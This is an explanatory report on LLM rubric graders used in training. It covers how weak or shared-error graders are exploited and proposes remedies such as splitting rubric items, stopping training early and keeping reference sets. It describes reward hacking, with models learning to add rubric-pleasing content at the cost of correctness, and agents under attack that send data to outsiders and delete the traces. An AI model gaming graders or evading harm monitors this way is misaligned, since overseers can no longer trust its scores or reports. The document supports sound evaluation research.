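With the weak grader, the reward kept rising after the model had stopped improving. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak grader peaked early and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the stronger grader was still improving when training ended.

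Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited items by type of mistake. In 36%, the response met only part of the item. In 35%, the grader credited something the response never stated, and in 29%, the grader accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

Using a better grader is the remedy with the most direct evidence, though it costs more to run. Another remedy is to split compound items. "Mentions the risk of loss and suggests an adviser" should be two items, so that the grader can't give credit for both when the response does only one. The grading prompt in this study already told the grader to require both parts, and that wasn't enough. The checklist research offers some support for splitting. In a manual check, lists drawn from flawed answers kept each item to one point more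 often (90% against 68%), and training with those lists also produced better models, but the lists differed in other ways too.

In this study, the grader checked the whole rubric at once, but developers can also ask about each item in a separate call. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites research in which separate calls and representative examples tended to bring graders' judgments closer to people's, while more complex rubrics tended to move them further away.

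### Items that reward adding more

Even a perfect grader can't penalize a fault that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three checkers compare the medical model's answers from before and after training with the stronger grader. The checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they could see the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they couldn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

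The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded responses for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Such items carried 90.2% of the weight, while items that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of "contains" items that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. It is much easier to list what an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. The evidence is correlational, and no people took part in the comparison. Still, models usually favour longer answers, so their preference for the shorter originals is striking.

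Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving more weight to rubric items about faults, adding items aimed at specific failures, and updating the rubric during training, but they tested none of these changes. The researchers on the checklist project did add an item aimed at a specific failure, after their model began writing overviews of an answer instead of the answer itself. They added a requirement to every checklist, at the maximum weight, that the response address the request directly and without irrelevant material. They didn't report how well this requirement worked on its own.

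Developers can also stop training earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric provided, then measured how much less probable the model rated those answers when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. It closely tracked the three checkers' rewards (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and gave a stopping time within 100 training steps of theirs, without an outside grader. Like those rewards, however, the gap depends on the rubric, so it can't detect faults that the rubric omits.

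### Errors that graders share

Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had three leading models rate the harm done by AI agents under attack on a scale from 0 to 6. Level 4 means an action affected someone else, and level 6 means a chain of harmful actions that grows more severe. The graders agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.91 on 188 records, but all three gave every level 6 case a 4.

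There were only three such cases, too few to lower alpha noticeably. The instructions may also have caused the error, since they told graders to score the "single worst outcome", which discourages them from looking for a chain. The correct label is debatable too. In the example of a level 6 chain, an agent sends data to an outsider and then deletes the sent message, but the scale rates deleting a message as less severe than sending one outside. The case is still a warning that graders can agree closely overall and make the same error on the cases that matter most.

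Owiredu-Ashley's remedy is a program that reads the agent's actions in order and looks for a chain. It caught all three, but they were defined by the program's own labels, so this isn't independent evidence. Asking separately whether the actions formed a chain might also work, and would be easy to test.

Using graders from different companies doesn't solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across companies. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, clarifying rubrics without human labels increased the graders' agreement with each other but not with people.

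### Keeping the reference set useful

A developer therefore needs the reference set to detect errors that all the graders share. The set must contain enough violations to give a reliable estimate of how many the grader misses. If it contains 50 violations and the grader catches 42, the catch rate is 84%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

The set can also correct the grader's figures. With f for the share of responses that the grader flags, t for its catch rate and e for the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags,

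violation rate = (f − e) / (t − e)

Suppose t is 84% and e is 8%, close to the rates in ShellBench's sample. If the grader flags 10% of responses, the true violation rate is about 2.6%, and nearly four out of five flags are false alarms.

These error rates hold only for responses like those in the reference set, and training changes the responses. For the financial rule, a model that loses reward for saying "invest all of it now" may learn to report what most people do, as response B does. If the reference set contains only blunt recommendations, the grader will still score well on it while passing more and more responses like B. People should therefore regularly label a fresh sample from the latest version of the model, starting with the kinds of responses that have only recently begun to pass.
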